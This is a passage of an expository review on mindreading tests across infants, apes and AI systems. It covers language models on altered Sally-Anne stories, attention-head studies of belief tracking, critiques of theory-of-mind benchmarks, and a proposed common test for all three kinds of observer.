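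The ignorance version could offer another way to separate out the memory bias. Only the infant saw where the marble went, so no shared memory competes with her own, and she should expect Sally to go to the box. Toddlers in ManyBabies 2, which used a similar scene, looked towards the mouse when the bear was ignorant. But they were at least 18 months old, and infants of that age no longer seem to have the bias. The same films might be more informative with eight-month-olds, if infants that young reliably look where they expect the bear to go.

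The first three rows of the table are identical. Goggles tests are evidence against rules about familiar cues, but not against the table's abstract rule. Only a mistake about identity, like the one with the two-coloured marble, would distinguish belief from registration. Kano and colleagues propose testing apes with such mistakes.

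## Language models on verbal false-belief tests

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, for "reasoning" models, to write out intermediate steps before answering (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

Infants can't take the Sally-Anne test because they can't follow the story or understand the question. Language models get extensive practice at both because they are trained almost entirely on text. The whole story also stays available while a model produces its answer, so the model has less to hold in memory than a child does. The training text almost certainly includes the Sally-Anne story, along with decades of articles that give the right answer.

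The test can underestimate infants, who may fail it despite understanding false beliefs, and overestimate language models, which may pass it without any such understanding. Bloom and German hold that a pass is informative and a failure often isn't. That view suits a two-year-old who has never come across the test, but not a system that may have learned the answer from the literature on it.

A model's failure can still be misleading, because models face auxiliary demands of their own. For example, a model trained only on text has to work out from words what a person can see through glass.

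### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tried to avoid familiar stories by using forty new tasks, half modelled on the Smarties test and half on the Sally-Anne test. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete a sentence in which Sam tells a friend what the bag is full of.

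Each task also had three true-belief controls, such as a story in which Sam opens the bag first. All four stories also had reversed versions, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. Each of the eight stories came with one question about the facts and one about the belief. A model solved a task only if it answered all sixteen questions correctly, which is very unlikely by guessing. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Most smaller and older models solved none.

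An earlier model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks in their first form, 60% after Kosinski revised them, and only 20% once it also had to pass the controls. Many of its passes therefore probably didn't depend on what the character could see or know. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski compared this last score with those of six-year-olds in Wellman's meta-analysis. If anything, the comparison favored the children, because they didn't have to pass true-belief controls, which many six-year-olds fail.

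Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and altered them so that the usual answer became wrong. One was the story about Sam. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 kept giving the usual answer:

| Alteration | Probability of the usual, now wrong, answer |
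|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

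Some other wordings gave less extreme results. GPT-3.5 was more likely to answer popcorn for the transparent bag when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, but an accidental double space in the story made chocolate the more likely answer again. Ullman compares such a model to a machine that gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right and fails on 213 × 261. The machine's average score would be excellent, but it probably wouldn't have learned to multiply.

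Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen two tasks out of forty, and that a model might fail with a transparent bag because it lacked the concept of transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that explanation by spelling out one inference at a time. In their stories a woman is delighted to find, for example, a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must fill in which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time. It did no better when the story added that anyone could see inside. Its score rose to 40% when the story said that the woman looked at the container, and to 90% when it said that she also recognised what was inside. When she instead recognised what the label said, the score was 27%, so the extra words alone can't explain the improvement.

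GPT-4 apparently had trouble mainly with inferring that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is. Working out what people know from what they have seen is a basic part of mindreading, and children seem to manage it by about two, although Pi and colleagues make the step sound like an auxiliary demand by calling it a common-sense inference. The failure therefore counted against GPT-4's mindreading, though not against its grasp of false belief in particular.

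*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people that the dispute had lacked. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA2-70B were nearly perfect on false-belief stories, as people were, and did equally well on newly written ones. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but 757 people also failed on half of them. The alterations were therefore harder than Ullman had assumed, although people still did better than the models overall.

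The same study shows that models can fail or pass for the wrong reasons. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it got every story of this kind right, so it had failed the original question by avoiding a definite answer. LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know, regardless of the story.

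### Newer models on altered stories

Most of these failures had disappeared by 2026. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations, in case his own had entered the training text. Every model they tested was perfect on ordinary Sally-Anne stories. On the altered ones, with half marks for a nearly correct answer or one that the model later corrected, the average scores were:

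| | Five other alterations (10 questions) | Transparent containers (2 questions) | "On" instead of "in" (2 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the stories that every model got wrong, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower is now in plain view on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues think the right answer is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. A simpler explanation for the error is that the plot resembles the standard test and so prompted the standard answer.

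The answer is also not as absurd as the scores of zero make it look, because Adu might head for the chest before he notices the suitcase. Nobody gave these stories to people, so we don't know how many would answer as Claude did. The result is weak evidence about what newer systems can do, because it comes from two questions per alteration and models from 2025.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning mostly helps models find answers they were already able to reach. For example, Claude with its reasoning switched off answered that Jake would believe a shoebox held shoes, even though he had filled it with toys and written "nike shoes" on it himself. When asked why, Claude corrected itself.

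Reasoning doesn't improve everything, though. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, from a reworded set of stories like Sally-Anne:

| | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
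| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |

These scores resemble those of children. GPT-4o did better when the character's belief was true, like a three-year-old. At high effort, o3-mini nearly always passed when her belief was false and usually failed when it was true, like many children from the age of four. Fabricius's explanation of that pattern would also fit the models, as would the pragmatic one. More reasoning doesn't always lower true-belief scores, since those of a related model, o1, rose from 37% to 49% with greater effort. A near-perfect score on false-belief stories alone can't show that a model is tracking what the character believes.

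GPT-5 also doesn't share the slight difficulty adults have in setting aside what they know. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this with Birch and Bloom's story. GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% whether or not the story revealed the object's true location. GPT-4o was far less consistent and sometimes chose whichever container now stood where the correct one had been, as though the character would search by position and ignore colour.

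On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points higher than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ reliably from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from October, still describes leading models' performance as brittle when a test's format changes. Both findings can be true, because a model can beat people on average and still fail on a variant that most people would pass.

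### What word patterns can explain

Some psychologists think that children learn about beliefs partly from language, and researchers can use language models to test how much children could learn from language alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that a model trained only on text shows what someone could predict from patterns in word use. If the model's predictions fully account for people's answers to false-belief stories, exposure to language might be enough to produce those answers. If they don't, people are probably drawing on something else as well.

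Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tried this with 41 models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They used 192 versions of twelve stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is present or absent. The last sentence broke off before naming a place, as in "John thinks the book is in the". For each version the researchers calculated

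log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. The result should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the owner had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% correct and the best reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each completed one story. For every model, word predictions combined with whether the owner had seen the move predicted people's answers better than word predictions alone, so the word predictions did not fully explain how people answered.

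The result applies to models of this size. Accuracy rose by about eight points with each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), so a much larger model might close the gap. Even a perfect match would show only that text *can* supply the ability, since models train on far more words than any child hears.

The models better explained a smaller effect. They were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence said what John "thinks" than when it said where he looks, and Trott and colleagues then found the same tendency in people. The size of the effect in people fell within the range for the models. The word "thinks" may suggest a mistaken belief simply because of how people normally use it, as the Turkish verb for thinking falsely does explicitly.

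### Inside two models

A model's answers alone can't show how it reached them, but researchers can also examine its internal activity. In a 2024 study described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues could read both the character's belief and the true state of affairs from the activity of two small models. The models evidently represented the two separately. But information can be present in a network without affecting its answer, so the next step was to change the activity and see whether the answers changed.

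Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Such models process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier words to the current word. Qwen has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all.

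The researchers wrote three kinds of material with the same structure:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has left or while she watches. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photograph.** A photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it. Where does the picture show it?
- **Code.** A short Python program makes `b` either a separate copy of a list `a` or another name for the same list, and then changes `a`. What does `b` contain?

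Each case includes a record of how things were, a change in the world, and a question about the record. Alice's belief is out of date if she missed the move, the photograph if it was taken before the change, and `b` if it is a separate copy.

The experiment on Qwen then went as follows:

1. The researchers took two prompts that differed only in whether the record was out of date, and arranged the places so that the correct answer stayed the same. They copied one head's output from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the model's preferred answer shifted. Repeating this for every head identified a group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, that responds to a mismatch between the record and the world.
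2. They did the same with prompts that differed in the correct answer but not in whether the record was out of date. This identified a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46, which retrieves the answer.
3. They then changed both things at once. The effect of each head was almost exactly the sum of its effects in the first two steps (a correlation of 0.98), which suggests that the model combines two separate operations.
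4. Finally, they altered the mismatch signal just before the last retrieval heads. In stories where Alice had missed the move, these heads had attended mostly to the old location. With the signal removed, they attended more to the current one. Adding the signal to stories where she had seen the move had the opposite effect.

So the earlier heads seem to signal which version of events to use, and the later heads then retrieve the place. Gemma showed a similar split between earlier and later heads. Every story had only two places, though, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the signal points to a version of events or just biases the later heads towards one of the two places.

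The same early heads in Qwen also handled photographs and code. Their pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with that for code. Adding the mismatch signal from photograph prompts while the model processed a story about Alice changed its answer about her. This signal shifted the answer 111% as much as the signal from other belief stories did, and the signal from code shifted it 75% as much. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, the code signal had only 23% of the normal effect on photographs.

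The attention heads can serve all three tasks because they respond to whether a record in someone's mind, on film or in a computer's memory still matches the world. Since the same heads work on code, which has no characters or story, the models are unlikely to be merely recalling the Sally-Anne script. They could still be using a more abstract template, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge.

Another limit is that all the false beliefs in the study had once been true, so the heads may detect only that a record is out of date. The study included no beliefs that were wrong from the start, such as the one in the Smarties test.

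Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the models have further mechanisms that deal only with beliefs, whether the same heads handle goals or beliefs about beliefs, and whether other models work the same way. They have not tested more varied stories either. Melanie Sclar and colleagues built a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models, and GPT-4o's accuracy on those stories was only 9%. Comparing the mismatch heads on stories a model passes and stories it fails would help explain such errors.

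### Are the benchmarks broken?

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most mindreading benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only whether a model can predict what someone will do, which they call "literal" theory of mind. They distinguish this from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act suitably in response. They argue that although we assume a person who can predict what others will do will use that ability when responding to them, we have to check whether a language model does.

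They had models play a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned one point and a loss cost one. They measured a model's regret per round, which is the average of

points from the best reply − points the model earned

and is 1 for a player who chooses at random. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted the opponent's move correctly 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86. If it had always made the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. Mixtral, another open model, did better but had the same problem, with 97% correct predictions and a regret of 0.54. A simple program that learned from the previous moves managed 0.08.

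This shows that a model's correct prediction needn't guide what it does. It is a weaker argument for treating models differently from people, because children are inconsistent too. The three-year-olds in Clements and Perner's experiment looked at the right place and then named the wrong one. If inconsistency made the test worthless for models, it would also make it worthless for three-year-olds.

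The models in the experiment are also old. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of newer models in two games. In the first, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, and the employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which was not reliably different from the human average. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent. At least one model therefore has the functional ability that Riemer and colleagues found missing, though doing well against a program doesn't require attributing beliefs to it.

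Another result is a warning about using such games to measure mindreading. Some models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and all of them earned more as a result:

| | Points without predicting first | Points when predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |

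Two of the three improved even though they predicted their opponent no better than chance. A higher score in a game, like a pass on a false-belief story, can have causes other than better mindreading.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute to two different questions. One is whether models give the same answers as people, and the other is whether they arrive at them by the same computation. Kosinski's results bear mainly on the first question, and critics use altered stories to address the second. Hu and colleagues think the second matters more, but they see two problems with altered stories. Developers can train a model to pass each published story it failed without improving its mindreading in general. And as critics write harder stories to keep ahead of the models, the stories require more memory and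 knowledge of physics, which are again auxiliary demands. Hu and colleagues recommend using open models that don't change between tests, listing the extra demands of each story and giving the same stories to people.

Ullman had already argued that a test can be valid for children but not for machines. We have reason to think that a child who passes uses roughly the same process as other people, and that she has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has. This answers Kosinski's suggestion that we must either accept that models that pass have a theory of mind or doubt the tests we give to children. But it gives no reason to think that a model that passes lacks a theory of mind.

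*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that small models trained on such benchmarks reached high accuracy while writing very short and less meaningful reasoning, so the tests may be solvable without explicitly simulating a character's mind. But a model can compute things it doesn't write down, and researchers don't ask four-year-olds to explain their reasoning before they answer.

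Qwen uses the same attention heads for beliefs, photographs and code. Children's success on false-belief tests may also rest on general processes, since they have similar trouble with false road signs, photographs and "what if" questions. If using a shared process meant that Qwen wasn't really attributing beliefs, the same could be true of many children.

The analogy has limits. Autistic children's difficulty seems more specific to beliefs. In adults, the temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, although some researchers question how specific that response is. People may therefore have an additional capacity for thinking about minds, and Sahin and colleagues found no sign of it in the models.

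A mismatch signal also isn't enough when several people are mistaken in different ways. If Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue and Carol thinks it is by the station, the model has to link each belief to the right person. Sahin and colleagues propose testing whether models do this. They cite Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, who found that models link characters, objects and states, and that a signal about whether one character can observe another controls which changes enter the observer's belief. Such a mechanism would be closer to mindreading than a mismatch detector, even if parts of it also kept track of variables in a program.

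## Comparing infants, animals and machines on equal terms

Infants, apes and language models have mostly taken different tests of mindreading. If they score differently, they may differ in how well they understand other minds, or the tests may just have made different demands.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should separate competence from performance, as psychologists do with infants. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the limits on each subject's performance, and describes three ways to do this:

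- Researchers can give the machine a human limit. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make an image-recognition network call it a dog, though people can't see the changes. When the networks had to view pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- They can give people a machine's limit. Networks had labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels tended to agree with the networks.
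- They can adapt the task to each subject. A psychologist who studies how rewards affect learning gives rats water and children stickers.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some signs but never acquired the grammar.

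In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. It can lead researchers to overlook unequal conditions. In some studies, for example, children sat on a parent's lap and dealt with another human, while chimpanzees dealt with a stranger of another species behind Plexiglas. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving people the same test. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) reports that, on a test with first-person videos, people who saw the last thirty seconds scored 88%, 72% and 78% on the three measures. A machine that scored 75% on the second measure would have done slightly better than people, despite getting a quarter of the questions wrong.

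### What a fair comparison needs

These arguments suggest four requirements for a test of mindreading:

1. Every subject gets the same information about what happened and who saw it.
2. Every subject can make the response.
3. Every subject takes the same control conditions, including one in which the character knows the truth.
4. Researchers compare the pattern of responses across conditions, including the errors, and not just the number of correct answers.

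The second requirement matters for machines as well as infants. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring the same ability in a more and a less demanding way. For example, they asked a model which word was most likely to come next in a passage, and also read the probability of the right word directly from the model. Reading the probability directly doesn't require the model to understand a question.

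The less demanding methods generally gave better results. The gap tended to be larger for smaller models, and this interaction was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. The gap also shrank as one model received more training. Like a two-year-old, a small model that fails a question may therefore have more of the ability than its answer suggests. But none of the four areas was mindreading, and Hu and Frank acknowledge that their idea of a "demand" is informal when applied to a language model.

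The third requirement reveals when models use shortcuts. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tested models that can process pictures or video on questions about what a character believed. GPT-4.0 and Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro got every basic false-belief question right, but models did poorly on matched true-belief questions. When LLaVA-Next-Video had only the video, it was right about half the time on each kind of question, but it got both questions in a matched pair right only 0.4% of the time. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so the model was almost always giving an answer that fitted one version and not the other.

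For the fourth requirement, researchers need to know which wrong answers children give. Suppose 60% of children say that Sally will look in the basket, 35% say the box and 5% say a bag. A model that says basket 60% of the time, box 5% and bag 35% has the same accuracy but makes a different mistake. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over the answers of (children's share × log(children's share / model's share))

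It is 0 if the shares are identical, and about 0.58 in this example (with natural logarithms).

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare vision-language models, which process pictures and text, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. On the theory-of-mind stories, one of six tasks, larger models better matched the answers of more able children, while the smallest models matched those of less able children, who were often younger. This similarity is more informative than two equal scores, but it doesn't show that small models reason like young children.

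### Infants and neural networks watch the same films

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to giving infants and machines the same test. The benchmark consists of short silent films in which simple shapes move around a grid. In each of six tasks, eight films establish how a shape behaves, and two test films show different endings.

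In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues collected 288 responses from 58 infants aged 11 months, who watched films of a moving shape at home over Zoom. The researchers measured how long each infant looked at each ending. They also tested three neural networks, two that predicted the shape's next movement and one that predicted the next frame of the film. For each ending, they found the frame where a network's prediction was furthest from what happened, and used the size of that error as the measure of surprise. They then converted looking times and errors to a common scale.

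| Task | Ending that should be more surprising | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | After two objects swap places, the shape goes to the one it used to ignore | Looked longer at this ending | More surprised by the other ending |
| Several agents | The original shape, and not a newcomer, goes to the object the original used to ignore | Looked slightly longer at the newcomer, but not reliably | The frame-predicting network failed |
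| Blocked goal | The shape changes objects although its usual one is within reach | No difference | The frame-predicting network seemed to succeed |
| Efficient agent | A shape that used to take the shortest path takes a needless detour | Looked longer at this ending | More surprised by this ending |
| Inefficient agent | Neither, because the shape has always taken needless detours | No reliable difference | More surprised when it took the short path |
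| Tool | The shape fetches a key it no longer needs | No difference | More surprised by this ending, but only if the barrier was gone altogether |

The infants and the networks differed most clearly in the goal task. Infants apparently expected the shape to want the same object, while the networks expected it to go to the same place. The networks had also learned to expect more detours from a shape that had already taken some, whereas the infants, if anything, found further detours surprising.

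Stojnic and colleagues conclude that infants have a comprehensive understanding of rational, goal-directed action, which is a stronger claim than these data alone support. Infants reliably showed the predicted looking preference in only two of the six tasks, and not across all six combined. The researchers use earlier studies to explain several of the other results. A machine that gave the intended response every time would match the theory behind the benchmark better than it matched these infants.

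The networks had also trained on thousands of similar films, while the infants had seen none. This makes the networks' failure in the goal task more striking, but the training may also have given them biases that the infants lacked. The networks were small and trained for this purpose, so their failures are weak evidence of what larger, more recent models can do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) had already presented a different kind of model, which uses explicit probabilistic reasoning. The benchmark tests expectations about goals and efficient action, and none of its shapes has a false belief.

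### Asking, telling or passing

Language models can't watch such films unless they also process images, but researchers can test whether they act on what others know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) tested this with a written game for two teams of two. The model reads who enters or leaves a room and which objects people put in which containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask or tell another player what is in the container, or it can pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, but passing doesn't.

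Suppose an opponent puts a ball in the bag, and the model's teammate leaves. While he is away, the opponent moves the ball to the box and puts a banana in the bag. If the teammate has to name what is in the bag, the model should tell him it is a banana. If the opponent had left the ball in the bag, the model should pass, because the teammate would already answer correctly.

The game has four tasks, which test whether the model can tell:

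- whether it knows the contents itself or should ask;
- whether its teammate knows them;
- whether its teammate's belief is true or false;
- whether the person who needs information is a teammate or an opponent.

In each task, a player that always chose the same plausible action would score 50%. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people. The people did well on all four tasks. When they had to act at once, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer models did as well as people at judging what others knew or believed, but none was notably better than chance at recognising when it lacked information itself. If a model had left the room while others stayed, it tended to act as if nothing had changed. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every task.

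Ackerman then gave the more capable models two easier versions without written reasoning. One listed what each player knew or believed, and the other replaced the action with a one-word answer about it:

| Average correct | Acting in the game | Acting with everyone's knowledge listed | Answering in one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| The teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% | 95% |
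| The teammate's true or false belief | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |

In the last row, models did worse in the game than on the one-word question, "What does B believe the bag contains?" Some of this gap probably comes from true beliefs, as it did for the models that processed video, rather than from an inability to act on false beliefs that models can name. The question counted only when B was mistaken, while the game also included true beliefs. Without written reasoning, models tended to tell teammates things the teammates already believed. A model that always did this would handle every false belief correctly and still score 50%.

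The difficulty with self-knowledge is more convincing because it also appeared in the one-word answers, but it still depends on how the models had to respond. The people could take as long as they liked, so models that reason in writing are the fairer comparison, and some of these models matched people on this task too. Ackerman notes that children recognise their own ignorance in a similar situation only after the age of five.

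The game was a good test in two respects. First, distinctive phrases from it were rare or absent in about 4.6 trillion words and word pieces of public training text, so models are unlikely to have seen it before. Second, capable models that had to act immediately got worse when players' knowledge changed more often, but not consistently worse when the story contained more events, which suggests they were tracking what players knew. The human participants, recruited through online groups about AI alignment, were too few and too unusual to represent people in general, and Ackerman uses them only to check that the game is clear.

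### What the monkey sees

Vision-language models can take tests much closer to those for infants, but they need to interpret what they see. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that such models do substantially worse than people on visual skills that develop early in childhood. A model may therefore fail a false-belief test because it can't follow the scene.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate the two problems. They showed 103 models an image of a card printed with characters such as "81", with a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. The models chose among four answers, including the intended answer ("18") and the camera's view ("81"). They averaged 9% correct, against 25% for guessing, and the best scored 34%. About three-quarters of all answers repeated the camera's view.

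Twenty-four of the models also took two control tests. They scored 90% when they only had to recognise that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but 26% when they had to rotate the characters without considering the monkey. On the full test, they scored 10%. Since they usually failed to rotate the characters correctly, their failure on the full test is weak evidence that they don't understand viewpoints. However, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got every question about differing views and 50% of the rotations right, but scored only 34% on the full test. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining the two abilities.

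Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing it from behind, so the monkey would see the back of the card. The intended answers turn the characters upside down, which would be right for a card lying flat between the monkey and the camera. If the pictures match the description, some models may have failed because the question was badly posed.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See*, found a similar imbalance with other tests. Models recognised intentions well but were worse at working out how things look to someone else, and larger models were no better at the second task. This weakness may not distinguish models from infants, since the toddlers in Woo's experiments also judged the orientation of pictures from their own viewpoint.

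### An artificial subordinate

Another approach is to train an artificial agent on a task designed for animals. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) recommend starting with the core mindreading of infants and animals rather than with the Sally-Anne test. They propose the task in which chimpanzees compete for food, because it has a clear goal.

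Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a version of the food-competition test on a grid. A neural network controlled the subordinate, while the dominant didn't learn or act. The subordinate earned 1,000 points for eating food the dominant couldn't see, lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant could see, and lost a tenth of a point for every step. To do well, it had to combine the positions of the dominant and the food with the direction the dominant was facing. After 20 million steps of training, it ate or avoided the food correctly, with occasional mistakes.

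The experiment shows that trial and error can produce behaviour like the chimpanzees' without language. It doesn't show that the chimpanzees learned that way, because they didn't have millions of practice steps. The network also received the dominant's direction as an input, and its rewards depended directly on the dominant's line of sight, so it could succeed with a rule about that line. Unlike Hare's second experiment, the task didn't test whether the subordinate remembered what the dominant had seen earlier.

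*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) came closer to testing false belief. It trained a network on observations of agents moving around a grid, and the network learned to predict their movements, including when objects had changed places and an agent might be mistaken. But Aru and Vicente note that the network had a full view of the grid, was trained on the correct answers and never had to act. An infant also watches without acting, but isn't shown the correct answer thousands of times.

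### One scene for three observers

Suppose researchers want to know whether an infant, a chimpanzee and a video model expect a person to act on a false belief. A woman repeatedly fetches a cup, which shows that she wants it, and then puts it in the left of three boxes. A man moves it to the middle box. The right box stays empty. At the end, the woman reaches for one of the boxes. There are three versions:

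- **Knowledge.** She watches the man move the cup.
- **False belief.** She is away when he moves it.
- **Ignorance.** She arrives after the man has hidden the cup in the middle box, and has never seen it in any box.

The infant watches a film on a parent's lap. The chimpanzee watches familiar people act out the scene and is given juice to sip so that it stays. The model receives the film one frame at a time, without captions or questions. Because a film differs from a live event, some infants should also see the live event, and some chimpanzees should see the film.

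For the infant and the chimpanzee, the researchers measure looking time after each possible reach. The model generates many continuations of the film just before the reach, and they count how often the woman reaches for each box. They can then calculate the model's surprise as −log P, where P is the share of continuations with that reach. For each observer, they work out

shift = (middle − left, with a false belief) − (middle − left, with knowledge)

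where "middle" and "left" are the looking time or surprise when she reaches for that box. Some invented results show how this works:

| | False belief: left | False belief: middle | Knowledge: left | Knowledge: middle | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 10 s | 14 s | 12 s | 9 s | 7 s |
| Model A | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 0.16 | 3.39 |
| Model B | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 0 |

The infants' expectations and Model A's predictions change according to what the woman saw. Model B always predicts that she will reach for the middle box, so its shift is zero. The infants' results are in seconds and the models' are in log probabilities, so the researchers should compare the direction of the effects, not their size.

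The events, the boxes, the three versions and the lack of feedback are the same for every observer. Other things can't be matched:

| | Infant | Chimpanzee | Video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | May get bored | May care more about juice than cups | Cannot lose interest |
| Training history | Months of living with people | Years with keepers, who belong to another species | Vast amounts of film, perhaps including similar experiments |
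| Memory | Must remember events seen once | Must remember events seen once | May still have every frame available |

Researchers can't give a model an infant's reasons for watching people, but they can reduce some of the other differences by limiting how many earlier frames the model has available, using a model whose training films they can search, and checking that each observer remembers where the cup is.

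The results would then support different conclusions:

| Reach expected with knowledge | With a false belief | With ignorance | What researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Left | No particular box | The observer tracks where she last saw the cup, whether as a belief, a registration or a behaviour rule |
| Middle | No particular box | No particular box | It tracks what she knows or is aware of, with no sign of belief |
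| Middle | Left or right | Left or right | It expects ignorant people to go wrong |
| Middle | Middle | Middle | It expects her to go where the cup is, with no sign that it tracks knowledge |
| Left | Left | Any | It favours the cup's first location, and passes the false-belief version by accident |
| No particular box | No particular box | No particular box | The test has not drawn out any prediction, so the failure is uninformative |

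If an infant and a model both produced the first pattern, they would be sensitive to the same facts about the woman, but might use different processes. If the infant produced the first pattern and the chimpanzee produced the last, the researchers would need to test chimpanzees with a scene that interested them more before concluding that the species differ in mindreading.
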